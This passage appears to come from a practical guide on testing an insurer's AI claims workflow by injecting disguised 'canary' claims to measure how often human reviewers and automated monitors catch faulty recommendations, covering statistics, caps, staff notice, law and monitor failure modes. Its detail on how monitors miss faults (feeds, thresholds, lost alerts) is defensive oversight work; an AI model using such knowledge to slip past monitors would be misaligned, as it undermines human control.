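The testers choose the limit by balancing the average number of cases before a false alert, which should be large, against the average number before a true one, which should be small. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains this trade-off for surgery. With a limit of 13, a false alert comes after about 500 canaries on average, and a fall to 70% triggers an alert after about 21. At 20 canaries a week, this is only slightly better than the weekly rule, which takes about 460 and 26 on average. CUSUM helps more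 when canaries are scarce. At five a week, it would detect the fall in about four weeks, whereas a weekly threshold of three misses, with about as few false alerts, would take about six.

*CUSUM* describes a simpler chart with no floor. With a target of 90%, each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1, so the line stays roughly level while performance is on target and climbs when it worsens. The chart is easy to read, but the reader has to judge the slope because the height alone means little.

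Some canaries are harder to catch than others. The hospital method has a risk-adjusted version in which a failure adds less to the score if the patient was already at high risk. Testers could similarly count a miss for less on canaries that reviewers often miss, once they have used each scenario enough to know how hard it is. Until then, they should keep the mix of easy and hard canaries roughly constant from week to week.

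### When nobody misses anything

If reviewers catch every canary, the sample-size formula can't be used, because an expected catch rate of 100% gives a required sample of zero. The testers can use the rule of three instead. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if an event never occurs in *n* trials, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule works because a miss rate of 3/*n* would produce no misses in *n* trials only about 5% of the time.

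After three weeks and 60 faulty canaries without a miss, the insurer's true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, reviewers would have to catch 300 in a row, which would take 15 weeks.

The rule also helps interpret Houston's record of 810 mock cases that analysts completed satisfactorily without recognising them as tests. Pooled, those cases give an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.4%. But only 16 of them were in forensic biology, too few for the rule, and an exact calculation for that section gives an upper limit of 17%. The standard for "satisfactory" was also generous in places. Hundl and colleagues explain that a fingerprint case in which no prints appeared still passed if the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

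### Canaries from the same template

All of these calculations treat each canary as a separate piece of evidence. Twenty claims for burst pipes under lapsed policies aren't 20 separate pieces, because whatever makes one easy or hard to catch probably affects the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of canaries from each template, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* is 0, canaries from the same template are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, reviewers catch either all the canaries from a template or none. Dividing the number of canaries by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent canaries.

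With five canaries per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 246 canaries therefore give about as much precision as 137 independent ones, and the testers would need 443, or 22 weeks' supply, for the precision they wanted. In the extreme case, where all 20 canaries in a week come from one template and the correlation is 1, the batch counts as a single canary. The correlation of 0.2 is only an example. The testers can estimate the real one after a few months of results. Template effects also make the alarms less reliable, since one unusually hard template can cause five misses in a week even when the reviewers are as good as ever.

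Repeating test items can also make reviewers look more consistent than they are if they remember the answers. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) analysed exam data with about 11.8 million seed items. They warn that examiners may receive feedback on a seed and reuse it when the same seed comes back, and that senior examiners are sometimes tested on seeds whose marks they helped to set. Both would make marking look more consistent than it is. Familiar test images may similarly inflate scores at airports. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its test images a year, and could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from better screeners and how much from familiar images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

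### What canaries do to the queue

The insurer's reviewers normally see ten faulty recommendations among 1,000 claims a week. Adding 20 faulty canaries triples the number of faults:

$$\frac{10+20}{1{,}000+20} \approx 2.9\%$$

Each reviewer now sees three faults a week instead of one, and two of the three are fake. People tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are more common, so the canaries may raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. Airports count this as a benefit and show test images partly to keep screeners alert. The insurer's catch rate, measured at a fault prevalence of 2.9%, may fall once the canaries stop.

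Adding sound canaries can't realistically offset the rise in prevalence. Twenty of them would leave it at 2.9%, and bringing it back to 1% would take 1,980, nearly twice the real workload. The only practical way to limit the rise is to inject fewer faulty canaries each week and wait longer for a result. At five a week, the prevalence would be about 1.5%, but injecting all 246 would take almost a year.

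Reviewers' time is easier to calculate. With 20 faulty and 20 sound canaries a week, and 20 minutes per claim, the team spends a little over 13 hours a week on canaries. If an hour costs the insurer $45, that is $600 a week, or about $31,000 a year, not counting the testers' time. The delay to customers depends on whether the team has time to spare. If ten reviewers can only just handle 1,000 claims a week, the 40 canaries will add 40 claims to the backlog each week. After ten weeks, 400 more claims will be waiting, and each new customer will wait about two working days longer.

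Canaries that test only the monitor take no reviewer time if the testers withdraw them before they reach the review queue, so testers can inject far more of them than a reviewer could handle.

### Rates in other fields

In most documented programmes outside AI, hidden tests make up 1% to 5% of the work, although some programmes go higher for a time. Several involve drug testing in the United States, where employers send laboratories prepared samples disguised as specimens from real employees. The rules for federal agencies appear in the Federal Register (2023), and those for the nuclear industry appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Blind performance testing*. The US Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) gives the history of a third programme, which has ended.

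| Programme | Share of work | Limits and changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen exam marking in England, 2013 | About 5%, or 10% at the International Baccalaureate | One board used more seeds at the start of an examiner's marking | Ofqual |
| Cabin bags at one European airport, 2015–2019 | 2.9% (target) | Other airports use 1% to 4% | Buser and colleagues |
| Bags in an earlier airport study | 2% of cabin bags and 3.3% of hold bags | Fixed | Hofer and Schwaninger |
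| Drug tests for US federal agencies | At least 3% | The requirement stops at 400 samples a year per agency | Federal Register |
| Drug tests in the US nuclear industry | At least 20% in the first 90 days with a laboratory, then 1% | At least 30 samples in the first period and ten in each later quarter; the percentages stop at 100 samples | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Drug tests in US transport | 3% from 1990, then 1% from 2001 | At most 50 samples a quarter from 2001; abolished in 2018 | US Department of Transportation |

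None of these rates shows what an insurer should use. Airport screeners take seconds over a bag, while the insurer's reviewers take 20 minutes over a claim, so the same percentage yields far more tests at an airport. The programmes also mix faulty and sound tests in different proportions. About 75% of the blind samples from federal agencies must be drug-free and untampered with, compared with about 10% in the nuclear industry.

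The form of the nuclear rule is more useful than its numbers. A percentage limits the burden on the laboratory, a minimum ensures that small employers still learn something, and a maximum stops large ones from paying for samples they don't need. But the minimum is low. A laboratory that got all ten samples in a quarter right could still have a true error rate of about 26% on such samples, though laboratories with several clients receive more of them.

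The nuclear industry and the exam board in the table test most heavily at the start, when they know least about the laboratory or the examiner. A new canary programme should instead start with a low injection rate because its containment is unproven. Once containment has held for a few months, the insurer can also test more heavily when something is new, by injecting more canaries for a while after it changes the AI, replaces the monitor or hires new reviewers.

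The transport programme's blind-sample rate fell to zero on January 1, 2018, when a final rule from the US Department of Transportation (2017) ended the requirement. In its 2017 proposal, the department said it had identified no laboratory problems with false positives since it last changed the rule in 2000, and that the discrepancies it knew of came from the manufacturers of the blind samples. It called the samples redundant after 25 years, since laboratories also faced regular inspections and employees could have a second portion of their specimen tested elsewhere. It expected to save at least $3.1 million a year.

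The argument is weaker for false negatives, because only employees who wrongly test positive have reason to ask for a second test. Similarly, the insurer's customers rarely complain about being overpaid. Federal agencies and the nuclear industry have kept their blind samples, although they rely on laboratories certified under the same national scheme. Exam boards have also kept seeds, and most use them for on-screen marking, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

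An insurer's AI probably changes more often than a laboratory's methods do. A long clean record would justify a lower injection rate, but the insurer should raise the rate again after each major change to the AI.

### Enforcing the cap

The injection tool should enforce the volume cap itself, so that a tester in a hurry can't exceed it. The numbers below suit the imagined insurer, and other workflows will need different ones.

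1. Before each week begins, set its limit at 40 canaries or 4% of the claims reviewed the week before, whichever is lower. In a new programme, use limits of 5, 10 and 20 first, and move up only after a week in which the testers accounted for every canary.
2. Draw the canaries at random from the approved stock, half of them faulty and half sound. Take no more than four from any one scenario.
3. Give each canary a random time during working hours and a random reviewer. Pass over reviewers who already have six that week or who have seen the same template in the past three months.
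4. At the chosen time, check the stop conditions, and inject the canary only if none of them applies.
5. If a stop condition applies, cancel the canary. Do not move it to a later date.
6. Record every injection and cancellation in the canary registry, with the reason for each cancellation.

The tool should suspend all injections when any of these conditions holds:

- The number of waiting claims is more than 20% above its four-week average, or a customer has waited longer than the insurer promised.
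- An incident is open, such as a system failure, a security breach or a storm that has brought in thousands of claims.
- Containment has failed. A canary is missing, its flag and the registry disagree, or a payment, letter or outside query has got out.
- The tool cannot find out whether one of the other conditions holds.

Randomizing how many canaries a reviewer gets each week matters as much as randomizing when they arrive. If every reviewer received exactly four a week, one who had spotted four by Wednesday could relax until Monday. Under these rules, reviewers get about four a week on average but may get none or six. Under the drug-testing guidelines for federal agencies, collectors should similarly spread blind samples randomly among real ones instead of sending them as a group.

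Canaries injected earlier in the workflow also count towards the weekly limit, and those that the monitor sends to review count towards the reviewers' limits. Under the template rule, a reviewer who gets four canaries a week will need about 52 templates in three months, although all ten reviewers can share the same 52. Houston's fingerprint managers take a similar precaution by assigning most comparison cases themselves, so that no examiner gets several with the same alias.

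The gradual start lets the testers find faults in containment while only five canaries are in the system. Hundl and colleagues count a gradual introduction among the main reasons for Houston's success. The laboratory sent its first mock cases in small batches and took almost three years to extend the programme from toxicology to audio and video.

The tool must not reschedule cancelled canaries, because they would then arrive in a burst just as the reviewers were recovering from a backlog. Injections can resume automatically once the backlog has been normal for a full day. After a containment failure, the testers should also withdraw any unopened canaries, and a named person should approve the restart, which should begin at five canaries a week.

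Suspensions also weaken the alarm. If cancellations leave only 12 faulty canaries in a week, the five-miss rule detects a fall to 70% only 28% of the time, instead of 76%. CUSUM doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on a fixed weekly number of canaries.

Suspending canaries during a backlog protects customers, but it means the insurer never tests its reviewers when they are under the most pressure, which is probably when they miss the most. The testers should therefore publish the number of suspended weeks alongside the catch rate. If the tool suspended injections in 15 weeks of the year, the catch rate covers only the other 37 weeks.

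## Permission, staff notice and the law

The insurer's injection tool can enforce a cap, but someone has to decide whether testers may put false claims in front of their colleagues at all. A canary deceives the reviewer who receives it, makes real customers wait slightly longer and may contain an invented document. The people responsible for each of these matters should approve the programme before it starts. They can approve the scenarios, the cap and the stop conditions without knowing which claims will be canaries, and most of them should not be told.

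| Who | What they approve | What they know about individual canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Head of claims, who owns the workflow | The scenarios, the cap and the cost in time and delay | Nothing until the canary has finished its path |
| Test team | The right answers and the readiness of each canary | Everything |
| Security | The injection tool, the canary flag and access to the registry | One person on call can look up a suspicious claim |
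| Legal and data protection staff | The documents, the staff notice and the use of results | One named lawyer can open the registry |
| Staff representatives | The notice and the rules on what follows a miss | Nothing in advance, and only team results afterwards |
| Suppliers whose systems or staff handle canaries | Tests that involve their service | Nothing, unless they have to help with containment |

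The test team should not report to the head of claims, who has an interest in a high catch rate and could warn the reviewers. Houston's Quality Division is independent of the laboratory's sections for similar reasons. Security needs access because a forged identity document could otherwise set off a real fraud investigation. The lawyers should decide whether the testers may forge one at all. GAO's investigators used counterfeit documents, but they were auditors working for Congress, and a private insurer shouldn't assume it may do the same.

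If another company employs some of the reviewers, that company has to agree to the tests. The AI supplier's contract may prohibit feeding the system false data. Anyone who lends their name to a canary, as police officers do in Houston, needs to know more about the tests than the other outsiders.

### Telling staff that tests occur

The usual compromise is to tell reviewers that tests occur, what the testers record and what happens after a miss, but not when a test will come or what it will look like. Houston's analysts work on this basis, and they know that tests occur because their laboratory rewards people for spotting them.

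The argument for telling reviewers nothing is that the announcement may make them more careful, so the insurer would never learn how they performed before it. The 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on marked ones supports disguising each test, which the compromise also does. It doesn't show that people must be unaware that a testing programme exists.

Complete secrecy probably wouldn't last anyway. Even with its gradual start, the insurer puts 75 canaries into the queue in the first four weeks. If reviewers recognised 5.9% of them, as Houston's analysts did, the chance that somebody would spot at least one is:

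$$1 - 0.941^{75} \approx 0.99$$

Houston's analysts were looking for tests, so unsuspecting reviewers would recognise fewer. But even if they recognised only 1% of tests, the chance of their recognising at least one would be 53%. Reviewers who discover a hidden programme will wonder what else their managers are recording, and some may start to mistake odd but genuine claims for tests. If the insurer wants a figure from before the announcement, it can ask experts to reassess a sample of claims that reviewers closed earlier. This deceives nobody, but it is slower and finds few faults when only 1% of claims have one.

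The notice also has to make it safe to disagree with the AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in a paper on human oversight that people can use their power to override a system only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. It recommends involving workers' representatives in the design of such systems. One of its examples is Poland's employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. If the service had been tested with canaries, an adviser might have noticed a faulty one but let it through on a manager's orders, and the catch rate would have counted that as the adviser's miss.

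### What data protection regulators suggest

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, comes close to suggesting canaries in its audit toolkit. The toolkit's *Human review* page mentions "mystery shopping exercises" as a way to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The exercises appear under "Options to consider" rather than "Ways to meet our expectations", so an organisation can meet the ICO's expectations without running one.

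The wording is also ambiguous. The ICO describes exercises "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means the tester supplies false information only after a reviewer disagrees with the AI, presumably to see whether the reviewer gives way. At the insurer, a reviewer might reject the lapsed-policy claim and then receive a message falsely stating that the AI has already confirmed the dates. But the ICO may have meant that the tester supplies false information to see whether the reviewer will disagree, which is what a faulty canary does. An insurer that cites the toolkit to support its canaries is relying on this second reading.

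Canaries could help an insurer to meet several of the ICO's expectations. The ICO wants a documented test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. It also wants a log of reviewers' overrides of the AI and their reasons, and reports of test results to senior management. Reviewers should have manageable caseloads and enough independence to challenge decisions. An insurer can use canaries to measure reviewers' catch rate, but a high rate doesn't justify giving them more cases than they can manage.

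The EDPS has since gone further than the ICO. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regular "red team" anomaly injections to keep operators attentive, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond each time. The injections should be used only where they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The checklist also calls for root-cause analysis after a failure, "not scapegoating", and for a review of the oversight procedure whenever the automated system changes. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal compliance tool, so a private insurer can use the idea but can't claim that the EDPS requires it.

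### Thin human involvement in recruitment

In March 2026 the ICO published findings that show why a regulator might want evidence of this kind. The findings draw on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that most of the employers believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went forward. But the evidence indicated that employers were in practice using the software to make decisions on its own.

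In the ICO's case study, software labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everybody but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates in the same process may get real human consideration. Since the employers volunteered and the ICO gives no count, the findings can't show how common the problem is, but they do cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight.

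Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection law, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the software doesn't count as meaningful involvement. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must apply safeguards, including a way for people to contest the decision and ask for human intervention. These rules took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

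An average catch rate could hide the pattern that the ICO found. Suppose the insurer's reviewers read the claims that the AI recommends paying but click through the ones it recommends refusing. If they catch 90% of wrong payments and 10% of wrong refusals, a batch with equal numbers of each gives an average of 50%, which looks respectable even though customers whom the AI wrongly refuses get almost no human review. The testers should report the two rates separately. Canary results from the review gate also don't apply to the 9,000 claims a week that the insurer's software settles without a reviewer. If the insurer operated in the UK, it would need the safeguards for any of those decisions with a significant effect, however good its reviewers were.

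The ICO's detailed guidance on these rules isn't final. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from March 31 to May 29, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will withdraw the previous version only when the new one is finished. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject, which the firm expected in 2026. That now looks unlikely, because the ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until November 20 (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

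### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and it divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be in a position to detect anomalies, to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard or reverse an output. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do:

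- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace

The last duty concerns notice of the AI, not of canaries, but an employer could sensibly announce both together.

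Neither article requires canary tests or sets a minimum catch rate. Canaries could still serve as evidence that reviewers are competent and that the deployer monitors more than the software. How much weight a regulator would give them is uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A provider that follows official EU standards is presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared.

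If bad canary results give a deployer reason to think that a system used as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, the deployer must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. The deployer should decide who will make that judgement before it injects the first canary.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the latest amendments to the Act, moved the starting date for the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits or scoring credit. The starting date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law is August 2, 2028. A system already in service before its starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities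 must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

The imagined insurer would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. In insurance, these rules cover risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, according to *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. The European Commission's page of worked examples, *Essential Services*, puts the management of health insurance claims outside that category, and water damage claims are even further from it. The classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Hadjistyllis (2026), *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*. However, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefits is high-risk, even though a person makes the decision.

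If the insurer operates in the EU, it already has a weaker duty, which applies to every deployer, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Under the amended Act, deployers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The insurer could use canary results to identify which faults its training should cover.

### Reviewers' own data

A missed canary recorded against a reviewer's name is personal data. Under EU and UK data protection law, the insurer needs a lawful basis for keeping it, and consent is a poor choice because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The insurer would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in checking that its safeguards work, after weighing that interest against the effect on staff. It should also carry out a data protection impact assessment, since the programme systematically records how people perform.

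Reviewers are entitled to know what the insurer records about them and why. The insurer can tell them this in the general notice without identifying any canaries. The notice also limits how the insurer can use the results later. If it gives the purpose as measuring the workflow, a manager will have trouble justifying the use of the results in a disciplinary case. Some countries also give employees collective rights. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance.

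A reviewer may ask for a copy of the results, which would expose the canaries and perhaps the templates behind them. The testers can make such requests easier to handle by telling reviewers about each missed canary soon after it closes and by retiring templates regularly. They can also store names separately from results and give managers only team figures. Response speed, which the EDPS checklist also covers, is worth recording only if the testers have a use for it.

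If software automatically suspended a reviewer after several missed canaries, as some English exam boards' systems have done with examiners, the insurer might be making a solely automated decision about its own employee. If the suspension reduced the reviewer's pay, the reviewer could have a strong claim to the same safeguards as a customer. The insurer can avoid this by having a team leader look at the missed claims and make the decision, provided the team leader doesn't simply approve what the software suggests.

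### The "hypocrite commits" affair

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux's live review process without the organisation's agreement. Developers called maintainers review every proposed change to the open-source operating system. Using invented identities, the researchers emailed the maintainers small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce security flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". No AI was involved, but the patches were in effect faulty canaries submitted for review.

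Wu and Lu said that as soon as a maintainer approved a faulty patch, they pointed out the flaw and offered a correct patch, so that no faulty code would reach users. Containment therefore depended on two people monitoring their email. They did not seek approval from the university's ethics board beforehand. The board later decided that the study was not research on human subjects, although its purpose was to see how human reviewers would respond.

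The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of Lu's group sent patches that the maintainers considered worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, accused the group of experimenting on them again, which its members denied. He announced that he would reject future contributions from the university and began to remove earlier ones. Volunteers then had to re-examine 435 past contributions from Minnesota and found the great majority sound. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch in the original test, which Wu and Lu had presented as evidence that such flaws can get through.

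The university's computer science department suspended the line of research and promised to investigate how the method was approved and to add safeguards if needed. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. They said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. That is a real difficulty, but the researchers could have approached a few senior people who would not review the patches, just as the insurer's testers approach the head of claims.

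The Linux project has since published guidelines that require researchers to get explicit agreement from each developer whose behaviour they experiment on. This is stricter than the insurer's general notice. An employer has some right to check work it pays for, but outside researchers have no such right over people who never agreed to work for them.

### A one-page authorisation

The insurer's authorisation could contain the following terms, with the scenarios, stop conditions and staff notice attached.

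1. The test team will measure how often the monitor and the claims reviewers stop faulty recommendations. Nobody will use the results to rank, reward or discipline a reviewer.
2. The authorisation runs from January 11 to July 9, 2027. A new AI model, monitor or supplier of reviewers requires new signatures.
3. The testers may inject only the attached scenarios. They will not alter open claims, and they will test fraud reports only in a training copy. They need written legal approval for any imitation of an official document.
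4. The cap is 40 canaries a week or 4% of the claims reviewed the week before, whichever is lower. The first week's limit is five.
5. Only the test team, one security officer on call and one named lawyer may open the canary registry. Nobody who manages a reviewer may do so.
6. Every reviewer receives the staff notice at least two weeks before the first canary, and new reviewers receive it before they start work.
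7. The testers will discuss missed canaries privately with the reviewer concerned, give managers team results only, and delete reviewers' names from the records after 12 months.
8. If a payment, letter or outside query escapes, the testers will stop injecting and phone the head of claims and the security officer within an hour. The insurer will correct the error and compensate anyone it has harmed. The named lawyer will decide whether to inform a regulator.
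9. Any signatory may suspend the programme at any time. Only the head of claims may approve a restart.
10. The head of claims, the head of the test team, the security officer, the named lawyer and the data protection officer sign below. A staff representative signs to confirm agreement to the notice and to the rules on missed canaries. Written agreements from affected suppliers are attached.

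## Testing automated monitors

The monitor is a good place to start once everyone has signed the authorisation, because it has no backlog, holds no personal data of its own, and records a score for every claim it inspects. The testers still have to follow each canary past the monitor, because an alert protects nobody until a person acts on it. Published monitoring methods rarely cover this later stage. Naveed and colleagues found that none of their 94 sources covered a whole production system.

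### Matched pairs

The testers first list the fault classes, or kinds of fault, that the monitor should detect. The insurer's list might include lapsed policies, inflated repair bills, duplicate claims and payments to the wrong person. Each class needs both blatant and slight faults, because a monitor that catches an $8,100 bill for an $1,800 job may still miss one for $2,100.

The testers then build each canary as a matched pair, with a faulty version and a sound one that differ only in the fault. For example, they pair the water-damage claim under the lapsed policy with a copy in which the policy is still in force.

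The sound twin shows whether the monitor is reacting to the fault or to something else in the file. If the monitor raises alerts on 40 of 50 faulty canaries, its catch rate is 80%. But if it also raises alerts on 30 of their 50 sound twins, its false-alarm rate on canaries is 60%. If that rate is only about 10% on the insurer's real claims, the monitor is probably responding to something that all the canaries share, such as a customer record with no history.

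For each canary, the testers record the monitor's version, the input it received, the score it gave and the threshold in use. If the threshold is 70, faulty claims that score 69 and 12 are both misses, but a slightly lower threshold would catch only the one that scored 69.

A monitor may flag a claim in a pair for a reason other than the planted fault. If it looks for duplicates, it may flag the second claim because it resembles the first, so the testers should use different names and addresses, inject the two claims some weeks apart, and choose at random which one gets the fault. A careless edit can also add a second fault. If the testers raise the total on a repair bill but don't change the individual prices, the monitor may catch the arithmetic error instead of the inflated price.

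### Four ways to miss a fault

A faulty claim can get past the monitor and its alerts in four ways before any reviewer makes a decision. The table shows what the logs would contain for the lapsed-policy canary if the monitor raised alerts at 70.

| Failure | Claims system's log | Monitor's log | Review queue's log | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor never received the claim | Sent at 10:02 | No entry | No entry | The data feed |
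| The monitor scored it too low | Sent at 10:02 | Score 41, no alert | No entry | The monitor or its threshold |
| The alert was lost | Sent at 10:02 | Score 83, alert sent at 10:03 | No entry | The connection to the queue |
| Nobody answered the alert | Sent at 10:02 | Score 83, alert sent at 10:03 | Arrived at 10:03, never opened | Staffing, or the rule that released the claim |

With a strict review gate, an unanswered alert only delays the claim. The unanswered alert becomes a miss if the software releases claims that have waited too long. If a reviewer opened the claim in time and approved it, the miss counts against the reviewer.

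Suppose testers inject 40 faulty canary claims over two weeks, and 13 get through without a reviewer's decision. Using the logs, the testers find that three never reached the monitor, six scored too low to trigger an alert, two triggered alerts that disappeared, and two triggered alerts that nobody answered. Reviewers decided on the other 27 in time, or 68% of the 40. The monitor raised alerts on 31 of the 37 claims it received, or 84%. A perfect monitor would prevent at most six of the 13 failures.

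This diagnosis works only if every log identifies a given claim by the same number. A missing entry may also mean that the log failed, not the feed. The insurer can check by comparing daily totals. If the claims system sent 10,000 claims and the monitor logged 9,700, then 300 real claims may have gone unchecked. But totals don't reveal claims that arrive incomplete. If the document reader drops the policy dates, the monitor will still log the claim and give it a low score, and only the saved input will show that the dates never reached the monitor.

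### Sanctions screening with synthetic names

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, has run a large test of automated monitors. Firms must not deal with people under sanctions, so their software compares the names of customers and payees with an official list and sends likely matches to staff. Most of this software doesn't use generative AI, but it uses scores, thresholds and alerts much as the insurer's monitor does.

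Real cases rarely show whether sanctions screening works, because a firm with broken software would report no true matches, just as a firm with no sanctioned customers would. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of firms that reported on their customer screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) built a tool that tests sanctions-screening software with names whose right answers it knows. Firms load the FCA's synthetic data into their own screening systems, according to a 2023 article by two KPMG consultants for the trade association UK Finance. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported that some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official list. In the 2026 results, 90% of alerts for exact names and 75% of alerts for slightly altered names identified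 the right party. As the FCA words them, these percentages are shares of alerts rather than of test names, so they don't show how many of the test names the systems caught.

The causes are more useful to an insurer than the percentages. An honorific could lower a name's score below the alert threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, and some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert.

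The FCA also describes real incidents. At one wholesale bank, a broken data feed left a set of transactions unscreened for a long time, and routine monitoring didn't detect the problem. At a retail bank, the software raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but the bank released transactions before anyone restricted the account.

Loading test names directly into the screening software would probably have missed the broken feed, which was further upstream. To find such a fault, an insurer must inject some canaries where real claims enter. The KPMG consultants add that low scores usually come from how the firm ran the test, not from a real weakness. They sell help with such tests, but the warning is sensible. Before blaming the monitor, the insurer should check that its testers put the data in the right fields.

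### Faults that appear between releases

Developers usually test a monitor before they release it, but its behaviour can change later without a new release. Barking Iguana's software blog post *Catching a Regression After the Deploy, Not From the Complaints* gives an invented example. A freight company's AI assistant passes a 600-question test on Tuesday. On Wednesday the supplier switches to a newer build of the model, and an overnight update brings in a reorganised document collection. One answer in six becomes vague, but nobody notices until Friday because response times and error rates look normal.

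Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2025. On August 5, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine change on August 29 made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A business using the model could have been affected without changing anything itself. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

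Canaries on a schedule would have had a good chance of meeting the larger fault. If each request had an independent chance of going astray, the probability that at least one of 20 canaries did so would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^{20} \approx 0.97$$

At 0.8%, the probability is only 15%. Even a misrouted canary might still get the right answer, so a small batch is unlikely to detect rare faults. The testers can run larger batches if they withdraw the canaries before review, but the authorisation would need a separate cap for them.

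Canaries also need to cover unusual conditions. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug in its coding tool, Claude Code, that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. For the insurer, the equivalent of an idle session might be a claim that a customer reopens after a month. Canaries that finish in one afternoon would never trigger a fault that appears only after such a delay.

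A sensible schedule is a small batch of canaries every day at random times, plus an extra batch after any known change to the data. Barking Iguana suggests recording the model's identifier with each result, so that testers can match a drop in scores to a change of model. If only the lapsed-policy canaries score worse, the policy data may be at fault, but if scores drop for every fault class, the model is a more likely cause.

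### Scores that vary between runs

A language model can score the same claim 76 on one run and 64 on the next. If the monitor raises alerts at 70, a single run shows little about how it handles that claim, so testers can run the claim several times through a copy of the monitor. If three of five runs raise an alert, they should estimate the chance of catching the claim at about 60%, since a real claim normally gets only one run.

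Because individual scores vary, the insurer should look for a shift in the whole distribution. Suppose the scores of faulty canaries follow a bell curve and normally average 84, with a standard deviation of 8. The monitor then catches 96% of the faulty canaries. If the average slips to 78, the monitor catches 84%, and the share it misses roughly quadruples.

In a batch of 25 independent canaries, the average score has a standard error of:

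$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{25}} = 1.6$$

An alarm that sounds when the average moves more than three standard errors from 84 would detect this decline in about 77% of batches. An alarm based on five or more misses would raise about as many false alerts but detect the decline in only 36%. Scores give earlier warning because they show canaries approaching the threshold before crossing it.

The insurer should track the sound twins as well as keep the mix of canaries constant. If the model starts scoring every claim ten points higher, the catch rate will improve, but the review queue will fill with false alarms.

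### An audit system that hid its errors

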